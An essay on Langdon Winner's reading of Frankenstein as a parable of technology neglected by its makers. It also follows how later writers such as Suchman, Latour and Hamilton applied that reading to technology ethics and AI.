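# Langdon Winner's reading of Frankenstein as a parable of technology out of control

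## The novel and the book that Winner wrote

Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein*, published in London in January 1818, tells of a young scientist, Victor Frankenstein, who gives life to a being he has made, and of the disasters that follow. Many people know the story as a warning against scientists who go too far. The American political theorist Langdon Winner drew a different warning from it in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a book about the fear that technology has escaped human control. In the last chapter, after seven chapters of political theory, he argued that Victor's fault was abandoning what he had made, and that whole societies now treat their technology in much the same way.

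### The story and its two texts

Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* begins in the Arctic. Robert Walton, an English explorer heading for the North Pole, sees a gigantic figure driving a dog sledge over the ice. The next morning his crew take aboard a half-frozen man, Victor, who tells Walton his story.

As a student at Ingolstadt, Victor discovered how to give life to lifeless matter and built a huge human figure. When it opened its eyes, he fled in horror, and it was gone when he came back. The creature, who is never named, hid beside a cottage, learned to speak by listening to the family inside, and taught himself to read. He learned who had made him from papers in a coat he had taken from the laboratory. When he showed himself to the family, they drove him away. He went to Geneva, killed Victor's young brother William, and planted evidence on a servant, Justine, who was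 executed for the murder.

Victor and the creature meet in the Alps, where the creature asks for a female companion and promises to leave human society with her for good. Victor agrees and sets to work in Orkney, but then he imagines the pair having children and tears the unfinished female apart. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's friend Clerval and, on the wedding night, Victor's bride Elizabeth. Victor chases him north until his own strength fails, and dies on Walton's ship. The creature mourns over the body, tells Walton that he will burn himself on a pyre, and disappears across the ice.

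Shelley published this story in two versions. The 1818 edition came out anonymously in three volumes, with lines from *Paradise Lost* on the title page in which Adam asks God whether he ever requested to be made. In 1831 she published a revised edition with a new introduction, in which she said she had changed no portion of the story. The students and staff of Marymount University who annotated Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* for an online anthology think she was not entirely candid. They point out that the later text drops the Milton lines, many of the scientific ideas and many of Elizabeth's more independent opinions. In their reading, Victor's own hubris brings on the disaster in 1818, while in 1831 he is at the mercy of fate or chance, so any judgment of what he did wrong depends on the edition.

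### Berkeley, 1964

Winner studied political science at the University of California, Berkeley, through the 1960s and received his doctorate there in 1973. His teachers included Sheldon Wolin, John Schaar, Hanna Pitkin and Norman Jacobson. In *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, Bennett (2021) places them in a "Berkeley School" of political theory, which read the old canon with a present-day political problem in mind, and he thinks Wolin influenced Winner most. Winner also reviewed rock records for *Rolling Stone* while he worked on the book. By 1977, colleagues at MIT, including the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, had commented on his drafts.

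In the preface, Winner traces the book to a speech he heard in December 1964 from the steps of Sproul Hall, the university's administration building. He does not name the speaker, who was Mario Savio of the Free Speech Movement, a student campaign against the university's limits on political activity. Savio told the crowd that when the operation of the machine becomes odious enough, "you've got to put your bodies upon the gears and upon the wheels". The machine was the university. Winner writes that its leaders had defined it as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service, and thought this progressive. He came to see in Savio's words the contradiction that a person may have to fight an institution and still be fond of it.

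He had the same mixed feeling about technology. In *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, a speech accepting a prize from the Society for Social Studies of Science, Winner (2021) recalled watching the US Congress set up an office to assess new technologies in 1972. The development excited him, but he found the office's methods too technocratic. He wanted ordinary citizens to have a voice in its work and the experts to read critics of technological society such as Jacques Ellul, Herbert Marcuse and Lewis Mumford.

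### A bizarre idea with respectable friends

Winner's book starts from the observation that sober, well-informed people kept writing that technology had got out of control. The physicist Werner Heisenberg wrote that technical civilisation had gone far beyond any control through human forces. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned that people were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them. The biologist René Dubos held both that technology cannot in theory escape human control and that in practice it was doing so. Winner says the idea is, on the surface, "patently bizarre". He wanted to know why so many intelligent people believed it, and whether anyone could put it in a reasonable form.

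Winner calls the idea "autonomous technology". Autonomy is at heart a political word, and an autonomous person or state is one that governs itself. Human will ought to govern technology, so to call technology autonomous is to say that in practice it does not. This claim doesn't require believing that machines have wills of their own. Winner took the notion most directly from Ellul, a French social theorist who wrote that technique had become a reality in itself with its own laws. Ellul often describes technique as pursuing, demanding and tolerating things. Winner reads most of this as metaphor and looks for the specific claims behind it.

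Winner uses the drier term *technics*, which covers physical devices, which he calls apparatus, as well as techniques, meaning skills and procedures, and organisations such as factories, bureaucracies and armies. He uses "networks" for large systems that link people and apparatus over long distances. In his sense, then, technology includes an army on the move and the railway timetable it follows.

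Winner quotes an obvious objection from Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending. Melman disliked talk of "a Frankenstein weapons system" because he thought it left people helpless. He wrote that men may be captives, but only of other men, and that the useful thing is to identify who makes the decisions. Karl Marx had made a similar argument a century earlier. Winner credits him with the first coherent theory of autonomous technology, since Marx described factory machinery as an alien power that drains the worker's life. But Marx also insisted that a capitalist stood behind the machinery and profited from it.

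Winner concedes a good deal here and calls his own approach one-sided. He takes from Ellul and Marcuse the reply that the people at the top may enjoy a comfortable position without controlling the system's direction. If the system's needs determine that direction, whoever is in charge has to follow it, and so would anyone who replaced them. Much of the book depends on whether that is true.

### Three beliefs under strain

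Runaway technology shocks people only if they expected to be in charge of it. Winner divides this expectation into three beliefs: that people know best the things they have made, that they have firm control over them, and that these things are neutral tools, good or bad depending on how people use them.

The belief that people understand what they make is an old one. Thomas Hobbes held that geometry is certain because we draw the figures ourselves, and that political philosophy can be certain because we make the state ourselves. Winner answers that "we" no longer know what we have made. Each person knows one or a few things well and takes the rest on faith, including most of the devices that keep him alive. The writer Arthur Koestler had blamed modern people for this, calling them urban barbarians who use taps and light switches without caring how they work. Winner thinks the charge is unfair,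 because nobody could learn more than a small part of what there is to know. Electronics makes the problem worse, because business that clerks used to handle on paper or face to face now takes place in circuits, where no one can watch it.

As examples of technology out of control, Winner points to weapons systems, freeways and power networks that seem to expand by their own momentum, and to inventions with consequences that nobody chose. He notices that the builders of large systems had the same complaint as their critics. The builders' remedy, "command and control", was to add more technology to manage what was already running.

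Winner spends longest on the belief that technology is neutral. Tools favour some ends and obstruct others, and he doubts that anyone would call industrial machinery neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society. People also trim their ends to suit the means they happen to have, a process he calls reverse adaptation. His hardest case is Lenin, who expected workers to take over the post office, the railways and the big factories and then do away with hierarchy. Lenin thought capitalism had already reduced administration to watching, recording and issuing receipts, which anyone who could read and do simple arithmetic could manage. Winner replies that as advanced production develops, it needs more specialised jobs and more work to connect them. He is convinced that a society cannot have both the output of modern technical systems and a communal life without division of labour and rank.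 The Soviet record persuaded him of this, but he thought the evidence from China, which was then experimenting with other ways of organising work, was inconclusive.

Schraube (2021), in *Langdon Winner's Theory of Technological Politics*, describes the resulting picture as an arc in which people make an artifact and the artifact then remakes people. The second half of the arc has slipped out of control.

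### 1 August 1914

In chapter 7 Winner turns to cases, most of them from war. In one, taken from the Pentagon Papers, analysts reviewing the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1966 found that the military was good at counting wrecked bridges and railway tracks. But it had no systematic way to tell whether the damage affected the enemy's ability or will to fight, which the bombing was meant to weaken. The next case is about whether the person in command can stop a system that lacks a way to measure whether it is achieving its purpose.

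On 1 August 1914, after Russia did not answer a German ultimatum, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered general mobilisation. The order set off the Schlieffen plan, in preparation since 1892, for a war on two fronts that would begin with a swift attack in the west. Winner takes the details from Barbara Tuchman's history *The Guns of August* (1962). Two million men had to move. Each of Germany's forty army corps needed 170 railway cars for officers, 965 for infantry, 2,960 for cavalry and 1,915 for artillery and supply wagons, a total of 6,010 cars in 140 trains, with as many trains again for the corps's supplies. The schedule specified how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time.

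Later that day the Kaiser had second thoughts. His ambassador in London had reported that Britain might keep France neutral, so Germany might fight on only one front or avoid war altogether. He summoned his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, and told him to halt the thrust to the west. Moltke said it could not be done. He said the arrangements had taken a year of work and could not be altered once settled, and that an army sent east without them would be an armed mob with no supplies. As Winner tells it, the Kaiser knew only the steps that started the mechanism, so his original order was for practical purposes irreversible.

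Winner gives only one sentence to Tuchman's belief that Moltke was wrong. The General Staff had an alternative plan in its files and revised it every year until 1913, according to a passage of Tuchman reprinted on the military history site Weapons and Warfare. According to HistoryNet, this plan was for an attack to the east and was drawn up as carefully as the Schlieffen plan, and the railway staff practised rerouting trains in yearly exercises. Moltke never asked the head of the railway division, General von Staab, whether a change was possible. Staab learned of the conversation only after the war. He took it as an insult to his department and, according to the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), wrote a book with pages of charts to prove that his men could have made the change.

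Winner fairly says that none of this was any comfort to the Kaiser at the time, but it changes the example, because the trains had not escaped anyone's control. A general was in a position to find out whether they could be redirected but did not ask, and the Kaiser knew too little to contradict him. Melman would have said the Kaiser was captive to another man. The Kaiser was nominally in charge of the machine, yet he could not tell whether redirecting the trains was really impossible. The episode is therefore good evidence against the belief that people understand what they have made, but weak evidence that nobody could have steered. Winner himself allows that such failures can usually be solved, in principle and in technique, but he worries about the one that nobody catches in time.

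### An excuse for everyone

If the man in command does not understand the system, he and everybody below him can also say afterwards that the result was not their doing. Winner begins with a trivial example, an error in a computerised bank statement. The customer says that something must have gone wrong somewhere along the line and leaves it there, because finding the culprit would be more trouble than the mistake is worth. On a larger scale, a presidential panel that studied the US Department of Defense in the late 1960s often could not discover where in the Pentagon an important decision had been made.

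Winner then turns to mass murder. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps, argued at his trial in Jerusalem in 1961 that he had been a small cog in a vast system. When Lieutenant William Calley was tried for the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai, the defence called him a mere cipher in the army's machinery. Winner remarks that "everyone is safe except the victims" in this arrangement, since Calley was in effect too close to the deed to be at fault and his superiors were too far away to know what was happening in the field or control it.

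Ordinary ethics has always allowed for excuses. A driver who injures a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a speeding car deserves less blame than one who was not looking. Such circumstances are normally exceptional, but in a large technical organisation they are part of the structure. The work is so divided that each person sees and contributes only a part of it, and anyone can truthfully blame someone else. Winner writes that under such conditions the very notion of moral agency "begins to dissolve".

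Winner's own cases do not fully support that. Courts convicted both Eichmann and Calley, and Winner accepts neither man's defence. He also rejects the plea of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who blamed unleashed technology for part of what the Nazis did. These excuses failed at trial. A smaller but still serious claim survives, which is that such excuses are always available, people find them intelligible, and someone who can count on having one has less reason to hold back. Winner values responsibility largely because it restrains people, but he admits that he has only preliminary evidence that this restraint is being lost. A retired general who had taken part in war games noticed that officers whose weapons killed at a distance were more willing to call in enormous firepower. Winner knew of no rigorous study. He suspected that programmers who did not fully understand their own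 programs would have the same excuse.

All this made Winner doubt a popular remedy, teaching ethics to scientists and engineers. He thought the aim laudable but could not see what good it would do to train people's consciences and then put them in an organisation "that mocks the very idea of responsible conduct". The Watergate scandal had recently shown that some officials arranged in advance not to be told awkward facts, so that they could later say truthfully that they had not known, a practice they called plausible deniability.

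## How Winner reads the story and what he draws from it

By the end of chapter 7, Winner has described systems that nobody fully understands, and excuses that almost anyone inside them can use. He opens chapter 8, "Frankenstein's Problem", by predicting that readers will call all this "altogether Frankensteinian", an old and discredited myth about science. He admits that it is easy to use active verbs for machines as if they were alive, and that some readers may think people who fear technology are only projecting their own trouble coping with the world. Then he asks, "Does the point refer to the book or the motion picture?"

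In Winner's summary of the Hollywood version, a brilliant but deranged scientist builds a creature from stolen body parts and celebrates when it wakes, but his assistant Igor has stolen a criminal's brain by mistake. The monster wrecks the laboratory and kills people until the townspeople hunt it down. Winner is annoyed that the filmmakers seem not to have read the novel, but he is also concerned with how they explain the disaster. In the films, a faulty part causes the trouble, and killing the monster ends it. If technology went wrong that way, a society would need only better inspection and someone to switch off the failures. The novel has no criminal brain, and nobody restores safety at the end. The creature wakes up harmless, and things go wrong because of what Victor does next.

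### The scenes that carry the case

After Victor flees the laboratory, the creature finds his bedroom, draws back the bed curtain, smiles, tries to speak and stretches out a hand. Victor runs again and spends the night pacing the courtyard. Winner calls this "a flight from responsibility". He stresses that the creature is still benign, has nowhere to go and has had no introduction to the world he must live in. Winner also doubts that the creature's ugliness explains the panic, and thinks Victor is terrified by his own success. Victor makes no arrangements for the creature's care, and more than two years pass before they meet again.

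By the time he meets Victor in the Alps, the creature has read *Paradise Lost*, Plutarch's *Lives* and *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, and he can argue his case. Winner counts a third of the novel as the creature's own words, and says this makes the book useful for his purposes. "Do your duty towards me," the creature says, "and I will do mine", and he threatens to kill Victor's remaining friends if Victor refuses. His first wish is to live among people. Winner takes the speech to mean that someone who invents something powerful and new must also give thought and care to its place in human relationships. Winner thinks the creature has the better case, although he makes it look stronger by calling the death of Victor's brother William unintentional.

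Victor answers with abuse at first, but then feels for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were", and admits that he ought to make the creature happy before complaining of his wickedness. Both agree that it is probably too late for the creature to join human society, so the admission leads only to the bargain over a mate. Winner remarks, "The problems caused by technology are to find a technological cure."

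Winner's previous chapter contains a real example. Analysts who found that bombing North Vietnam was not working recommended a barrier of new weapons and sensors across the demilitarised zone. They expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it eventually, so they planned to keep improving it. Victor, by contrast, stops to think about his second project, a female companion for the creature, before he finishes it. He fears that the pair would have children, and he realises that the female has agreed to nothing and may make demands of her own. He destroys her while the creature watches. In Winner's words, Victor is acting on "what he believes to be a heroic responsibility". He has still done nothing for the creature he already made, who now tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master".

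### Insufficient care

Winner concludes that the whole novel is about the plight of "things that have been created but not in a context of ...". Victor makes something new and then puts all his energy into trying to forget it. He has no plan for the creature's life, and the creature eventually forces one on him. This is the neglect reading with a trace of the hubris reading, because Winner also accuses Victor of a thirst for power and an unquestioned faith in progress.

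Winner offers the novel's epigraph, the lines from Milton on the title page, as his best evidence. The lines support his reading because they present the story from the side of the creature, who had no say in being made. But he quotes the novel from a Penguin reprint of the 1831 text. According to the study guide crossref-it.info's *More on some differences between the texts of 1818 and 1831*, the 1831 text dropped the epigraph, although some modern editors put it back. Winner knew that the texts differed and referred readers to a modern edition of the 1818 version for comparison. The epigraph is good evidence about the book Shelley published in 1818, but weaker evidence about the text he quotes. The 1831 text also fits less well with a charge of negligence against Victor, because it puts him more at the mercy of fate than the 1818 text does.

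Winner also suggests that Mary Shelley may have been answering her husband. Percy Shelley saw Prometheus, the rebel who gave fire to humanity, as a symbol of reason and of a society that people could make new. In the preface to his play *Prometheus Unbound*, he wrote that he would rather be damned with Plato and Francis Bacon than go to heaven with William Paley and Thomas Malthus. Winner is struck that Percy included Bacon, who advocated gaining power over nature through science. He thinks Mary Shelley may have found a "hidden agenda for trouble" in that side of her husband's hopes and tried to restore the tragic flaw that he wanted to remove. The play came out in 1820, two years after the novel, so she could only have been answering ideas that Percy already held when she wrote it.

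### From one inventor to a whole culture

Winner applies the novel to modern society, writing that if his earlier arguments have any validity, Victor's problems have probably become those of a whole culture. He explains how this could happen without anyone behaving as wildly as Victor does. People develop a technology with intelligence, inventiveness and concern, but once it plainly works, these qualities have less and less influence on what it does to the world. People start using it without noticing how it rearranges their lives, and they leave its management to experts.

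Winner traces this to the nature of technical activity. The point of an invention, he says, is "to have something and have it over with". People want goods without having to understand the factory, and electricity without having to think about how it reaches them. He therefore calls technology a "license to forget", and is convinced that this is the main source of people's passivity towards it. He does not deny its benefits in health, mobility and comfort.

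Part of the comparison with Victor holds up well. In both cases, the makers give their creation close attention only until it works, although it goes on affecting people. Someone who kept watching might have prevented some of the harm in each case. This is enough to support Winner's central point that makers are still responsible for their creation after it works.

The comparison is weaker on who does the neglecting. Victor worked alone, kept a diary of the work, and could have gone back to the laboratory the next morning. A power network has thousands of makers, none of whom can go back to it as Victor could. Winner had argued in chapter 7 that in such systems nobody can say, "I did this thing. I knew what I was doing." Victor could truthfully say the first sentence and much of the second. Blaming a whole culture comes close to the situation Winner had complained of, in which blame is spread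 so widely that nobody has to accept it.

Victor also knows what he is trying to forget. Most people who switch on a light never knew how the power station worked, and Winner had defended them against Koestler's charge of barbarism. "Forgetting" is a strange name for that ignorance, and it is hard to call it negligence. The motives also differ. Victor flees because his creature horrifies him, whereas people stop thinking about a power station because they are satisfied with it. The two cases are a little more alike if, as Winner suggests, Victor was frightened by his own success, but frightened people and satisfied people still need different kinds of persuasion.

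Winner's reading departs most from the novel in who is owed care. In the novel, Victor owes it to the creature, who suffers and can say what he wants from Victor. Winner calls technology "an unfinished creation, largely forgotten and uncared for", but a motorway cannot suffer, so its makers owe that care to the people who live with it.

Some of Winner's other examples fit one half of the comparison better. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had written that a programmer could set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and would then deserve neither full credit nor full responsibility for the results. Winner asked what would stop such a program from developing "a lethal edge". The program still has an identifiable maker, as in the novel, but one who understands less than Victor did. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", which Winner discusses in his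 first chapter, is a closer parallel for the large systems. Its many characters live underground, depend entirely on a vast Machine, and can no longer imagine living any other way. Their neglect comes from comfort. But the story has no one like Victor, so there is no moment when one person could plainly have turned back.

Winner's step from the story to real technology is most defensible as a claim about how societies organize themselves. They employ people to build a system and keep it running, but often nobody has the job of finding out what it is doing to the people who depend on it. This failure can occur without anyone intending harm, which explains why Winner looks for remedies in politics and expects little from better consciences alone.

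### Two opposite errors

Winner says this conclusion helps "very little" unless the people who build and maintain technology are willing to reconsider their work. Victor could not do that, because he went from one false belief to its opposite, and both excused him from further effort. At first he expected his creature to be perfect, so it would need no more attention. Later he decided that it was a disaster and that no attention could help it.

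Both attitudes were easy to find in the America of the 1970s. To illustrate the faith in progress, Winner quotes a 1972 speech in which Vice President Spiro Agnew predicted supersonic airliners and then still better ones, because mankind was not going to stop at the Boeing 747. Winner expected other readers to go to the opposite extreme, despairing and blaming "those in power". The rest of the chapter is for people who reject both conclusions and think the work can still be changed.

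### Technology as legislation

Most of the influential work on technology policy at the time treated technology as a source of side effects. People in this field tried to predict the risks, put a price on them, share the costs fairly and find political support for this. They asked how much the public would pay for cars that did not pollute, or whether the noise of a city airport outweighed its convenience. Winner puts the ecology movement, Ralph Nader's consumer campaigns and official technology assessment in this group. He expected them to do well because they accepted the ordinary politics of competing interests, but he was critical of some of the results. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 obliged US government agencies to study the likely effects of their projects, and he remarks that it had created a small industry of writing impact statements, much of it influenced by public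 relations.

Winner argues that technology is itself legislation, in reply to the regulators' premise that it now requires legislation. A transport or energy system settles how people live and work, much as a law does, and they cannot easily opt out of it. New technologies are therefore like additions to a constitution, but ones that citizens have hardly debated. He imagines the American founders sleeping silently through the Philadelphia convention of 1787, and says the modern public has responded to its own constitutional questions in much the same way. He calls this somnambulism, or sleepwalking, rather than determinism, a choice that matters to his argument because a sleepwalker can still wake up and change course.

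Technical systems resemble statutes most in their effects. Their origins are very different, since a statute has known authors, a date and a procedure for repealing it. Winner could fairly answer that technical systems' lack of these is exactly his complaint. But he goes too far when he says that the decision to use something at all "far outweighs" the question of how to use it. If the German railway staff were right about 1914, the same trains could have gone east, which would have made a very great difference. A few pages later he argues that societies can build systems of production, energy and transport that may or may not suit self-governing citizens. If so, the form a technology takes matters as well as the decision to have it.

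The two approaches are closer in Schraube's account of how the theory later developed. Schraube compares innovation to legislative acts and concludes that it needs public debate, for instance in citizens' panels or technology assessment agencies. In 1977 Winner had placed technology assessment among the methods that missed the point. Schraube also treats the unintended effects of technology as even more politically significant than the intended ones, because nobody has adequately imagined what they will mean for human life, a failure close to Victor's with the creature.

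### Rules for building, and doubts about them

Winner phrases his recommendations in the conditional, as things he *could* propose. The people who will live with a technology should take part in planning and controlling it. Non-experts should be able to understand it easily. It should be flexible enough not to leave a permanent mark on people's lives. He would judge a technology worse the more dependency it creates, because people who rely for their existence on a system they do not understand are in no position to change it. He would also revive an older sense of which means are appropriate to a purpose, so that people could reject a technology as well as accept it.

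He then says that his only innovation may have been "to use my hat as a megaphone". Existing technologies occupy the space and use up the resources that new ones would need, and no one has a body of knowledge about how to build differently. Winner doubts Lewis Mumford's suggestion of a return to small-scale craft, because the world that supported it has vanished. The counterculture of the late 1960s tried to change society by changing consciousness. Winner notes that members of the management team began to wear bell-bottoms and medallions, but the technical structures stayed as they were.

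Winner had argued against Lenin that advanced production requires specialised work. A rule that non-experts must be able to understand a system would exclude much of that work, a further difficulty he does not address here. Nor does he estimate how much output he would be willing to give up.

### Unplugging in order to learn

Winner's own proposal begins with a remark by Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist who had chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg wrote that technology is no juggernaut, because people made it and can tear it down or modify it at will. Winner considers this almost pure fantasy as a description of what happens, but he takes it seriously as a method. People would disconnect a technology for a time to find out what it had been doing for them and to them. He calls this "epistemological Luddism" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge).

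The procedure resembles an experiment in which a group agrees in advance to do without something, perhaps the car, the telephone or television. Winner expects its members to feel something like an addict's withdrawal, and wants them to record every new discomfort and need as data. They then decide whether to use the device again, and how. People who want to reform a factory, school or public agency could do the same by disconnecting an important link in its organisation. Winner admits that the likely result is "some variety of chaos and confusion", but thinks this would at least expose confusion that was already there.

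Winner expected to be accused of inviting people to smash machines. He says he does not propose taking a sledgehammer to anything, and he rules out any act that would endanger life or safety. He also defends the original Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery during the industrial revolution. By his account, they asked whether a machine improved both the product and the work, and objected if it didn't do both. Victor's destruction of the unfinished female in the novel is much closer to the smashing that Winner rejects. Victor takes her apart to prevent a danger, and learns nothing about how to live with the creature who already exists.

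One part of the proposal is hard to reconcile with the promise of safety. Winner says the best experiments would be to refuse to repair systems as they break down and to "let dying artifice die". His examples of systems that society is propping up include water supply, power and sewers. Letting those fail would endanger people, including many who had never agreed to an experiment. The voluntary version is much safer but shows less. Someone who gives up a car for a week in a city built for cars learns how much he depends on it, but not what life would be like in a city built for people on foot.

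Winner's later remarks favour the voluntary version. Nordmann (2021), in *Epistemological Luddism*, quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner recommends "tiny, modest steps". Winner says that anyone with a plan to reconstruct technological society should first disconnect from one crucial part of it for a week or a month and see what problems and possibilities appear. Over the years he had set his students a version of this exercise. Each student chose a technology they depended on every day, gave it up for a week and wrote down what happened, and the class then discussed the findings. Nordmann thinks that dismantling infrastructure is not an option for Winner at all, and that the way forward probably involves more and better technologies rather than fewer. He sees the coronavirus pandemic as a large experiment of the same kind, though nobody had agreed to it.

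### Prometheus without a contrivance

Winner ends with the myth in Mary Shelley's subtitle, which he traces to Aeschylus's tragedy *Prometheus Bound*. Zeus has had Prometheus chained to a rock for stealing fire. Prometheus says that fire taught mortals every craft, and he lists what they gained, from brick houses to sailing ships. He also says that he gave them "blind hopes", which stopped them from foreseeing their doom. But he complains that he has no contrivance to free himself from his present suffering.

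Winner sees Prometheus's problem as "something like our own". The comparison is loose, since Prometheus is suffering Zeus's punishment for a theft, and his inventions have not turned against him. Winner focuses on the inventor who has made a device for every purpose except freeing himself. He writes that people face permanent bondage to their works if they can no longer fundamentally reconsider and rebuild them, but that there is "a prospect of liberation" if they can still think of taking them apart, learning from them and starting again.

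## How the reading entered technology ethics and writing about AI

Since 1977 many other writers have blamed Victor for abandoning his creature, often without mentioning Winner. They could have got the idea from the novel, where the creature makes the same complaint in the Alps, so a resemblance to Winner's chapter is weak evidence of his influence. A citation is much better evidence, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, clearly cites him.

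### Suchman on remote control

In December 2018 Suchman addressed a San Francisco conference on living with monsters. She gave her talk the same title as Winner's chapter and quoted his line about things created without sufficient care. She began with a photograph from 1 May 2011, in which President Barack Obama and his advisers watch the raid on Osama bin Laden by video. They had started the operation and could now only watch, and Suchman called this a modern case of Frankenstein's problem.

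It is an odd example of neglect, since everyone in the room is still watching. It fits better with Winner's earlier chapter on commanders who lose control of what they have started. That chapter quotes a report on the air war in Indochina, which described an operator in an air-conditioned trailer, hundreds of miles from the battle, who saw people only as blips and flashing lights. Winner feared that distance would make killing easier, while Suchman was more concerned with what people at a distance are still responsible for.

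In April 2016 Suchman testified at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva that algorithms are inherently limited in their ability to tell legitimate targets from other people, a distinction the laws of war require. The report Winner quoted had made a simpler version of the point, that a seismic sensor cannot tell a truck full of arms from a school bus. The campaign Suchman had joined was less worried about humanoid killer robots than about the gradual automation of ordinary military systems.

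Suchman's other example was Sophia, a humanoid robot that appeared at the United Nations in 2017 and said it was there to help humanity create the future. She considered it little more than an animated mannequin in a scripted conversation. She pointed out that Shelley has little interest in what gives the creature his abilities, but that this question is crucial for a real robot. The difference matters when using the novel to think about AI, because the comparison can lead people to assume that a machine has a mind without checking.

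Suchman's conclusion differs from Winner's. She thinks nobody can control the whole life of a technology, and she proposes continued engagement with it instead, which may mean opposing it. She had supported the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone video. She argued that people who cannot control a technology are still implicated in its future. By this argument, an engineer may truthfully say that a system was beyond his control, one of the excuses Winner described, and still have to answer for his part in it. She leaves open the harder question of how much each of thousands of participants must answer for.

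Some writing about AI draws on Winner's work without relying on *Frankenstein*. For example, in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, a chapter for a book on Winner's legacy, Williams (2026) asks what AI systems actually do and how they do it.

### Latour's children and Hamilton's professor

The French sociologist Bruno Latour reached the same verdict on Victor as Winner did. In *Love Your Monsters*, Latour (2012) wrote that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, not inventing him "through some combination of hubris and high technology." He wanted people to care for their technologies as they do for their children. The Breakthrough Institute, the Californian think tank that published the essay, wrote in *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* that technologies, like children, will go wrong and so need continual care.

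None of the essay's ten notes cites Winner. When Latour compares neglected technologies to children whose education has been cut short, he refers readers to his own *Aramis*, a book about an automated train project that Paris developed and then dropped. He may have known Winner's chapter, but the essay contains no evidence that he drew on it. He also quotes the creature's claim that misery made him a fiend, which is enough to suggest the neglect reading without Winner.

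Latour's main objection was to the belief that mastery over nature frees people from looking after it. He thought that every new technology ties people to more things and that unintended consequences are normal, so green politics should not try to stop innovation. He likewise read the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before the science is certain, as a duty to follow an action through to its consequences. Many people on both sides of the debate read it as a rule against doing anything risky. His example was the French blood scandal of the 1980s, when officials waited for experts to agree while hundreds of patients received blood contaminated with the AIDS virus.

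Winner also wanted care, but he wanted people to keep the power to refuse a technology or take it apart. Parents have no such power over a child, and Latour's comparison makes dismantling a technology look cruel. But in Latour's own example, the officials needed to stop using that blood, however devoted they were to the transfusion service. Latour could accept this, because his version of precaution allows early action, but his advice to love a technology doesn't help people decide when to give it up.

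The Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton objected to Latour's choice of villain. In *Love Your Scapegoats*, he rewrote the plot to make Victor the anxious assistant of his chemistry teacher, Professor Waldman. When the creature wakes, Victor runs away, but Waldman is delighted, makes more monsters and uses them to control the world. Hamilton thought Latour was scolding the people who had at least admitted a mistake. For environmentalists, he wrote, the enemy is "not Frankenfoods but Monsanto, not oil but Exxon". He called for a pause and for someone wiser to take Waldman's place.

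Hamilton was answering Latour and does not mention Winner, but part of his objection also applies to Winner. Winner blamed the public's passivity mainly on forgetting, and a company that profits from a harmful product has not forgotten it. He also treated blaming "those in power" as a kind of despair. Hamilton also attacks people who try to smuggle a code of ethics into Waldman's laboratory, but this criticism does not apply to Winner, who had the same doubts about ethics lessons for engineers.

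Winner and Hamilton disagree about whether replacing Waldman would help. Winner had argued, against Melman and Marx, that a new person in charge would face the same demands from the system. But his own example of the German trains in 1914 supports Hamilton's view, since a chief of staff who had consulted his railway division might have sent the trains east.

### An edition for engineers

Suchman quoted the novel from Guston, Finn and Robert's *Frankenstein* (MIT Press, 2017), which adds notes and essays for "scientists, engineers, and creators of all kinds", the sort of people Winner wanted to persuade. The reviewer for Lawfare thought it fair to ask whether the mention of scientists and engineers was more than a marketing gimmick. The edition is also not committed to the neglect reading, as the overview on its website suggests that the tale can be read as "the ultimate parable of scientific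 hubris".

Josephine Johnston, then director of research at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, contributed an essay on what scientists owe their creations and their responsibility for the harm those creations cause. According to The Hastings Center's *In New Frankenstein Edition, Hastings Scholar Asks*, she says Victor's error was "failing to think harder about the potential repercussions of his work". She contrasts him with the scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in the mid-1970s to consider the risks of recombinant DNA, and with others who called for a moratorium on editing genes that children would inherit.

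Johnston thinks Victor is at fault before the creature opens his eyes because, unlike these scientists, he did not stop to think before going further. Winner puts most of the blame on what Victor does afterwards. Johnston also objects to Victor's secrecy, and in The Hastings Center's *Hastings Scholar on Public Radio's "Science Friday"* she calls the novel an argument for science that is thoughtful and "certainly not done in secret". Openness would help outsiders ask questions early, but it would help less with the organisations Winner described, in which an inquiry with full access could not find out who had made a decision.

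### Who answers for Minsky's program

Winner had raised the question of AI in 1977, when he objected to Minsky's remark about programmers who do not understand their own programs. Minsky was answering Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program and had argued that reliable computers do only what people tell them to. Winner suspected that Minsky was thinking of pleasant surprises, such as brilliant play at checkers. If the surprise is deadly, the same reasoning gives the programmer an excuse, and Winner does not say who should answer for the harm instead.

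Minsky's argument leaves people with more responsibility than Winner allows. Someone without full responsibility can still have a great deal of it. A programmer who cannot predict what a program will do usually knows this and decides to run it anyway. He can answer for that decision, and so can the employer who paid for the program and whoever released it to the public.

Winner returned to the subject in *Frankenstein*, an essay he first presented in Geneva in 2016 and published on the website Resilience in 2017. He argued that people who seek power through science usually recognise their obligations late, if at all. Prominent figures were warning that AI might end the human race, yet hardly any proposed a halt. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed by hundreds of computer scientists and technology professionals, recommended more research to make AI beneficial. Winner thought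 it read like something Victor and his colleagues at Ingolstadt might have circulated. He also complained that nobody had invited the workers whose jobs were at risk to join the debate.

The complaint about a halt has been out of date since March 2023, when the same institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

### Looking after the product

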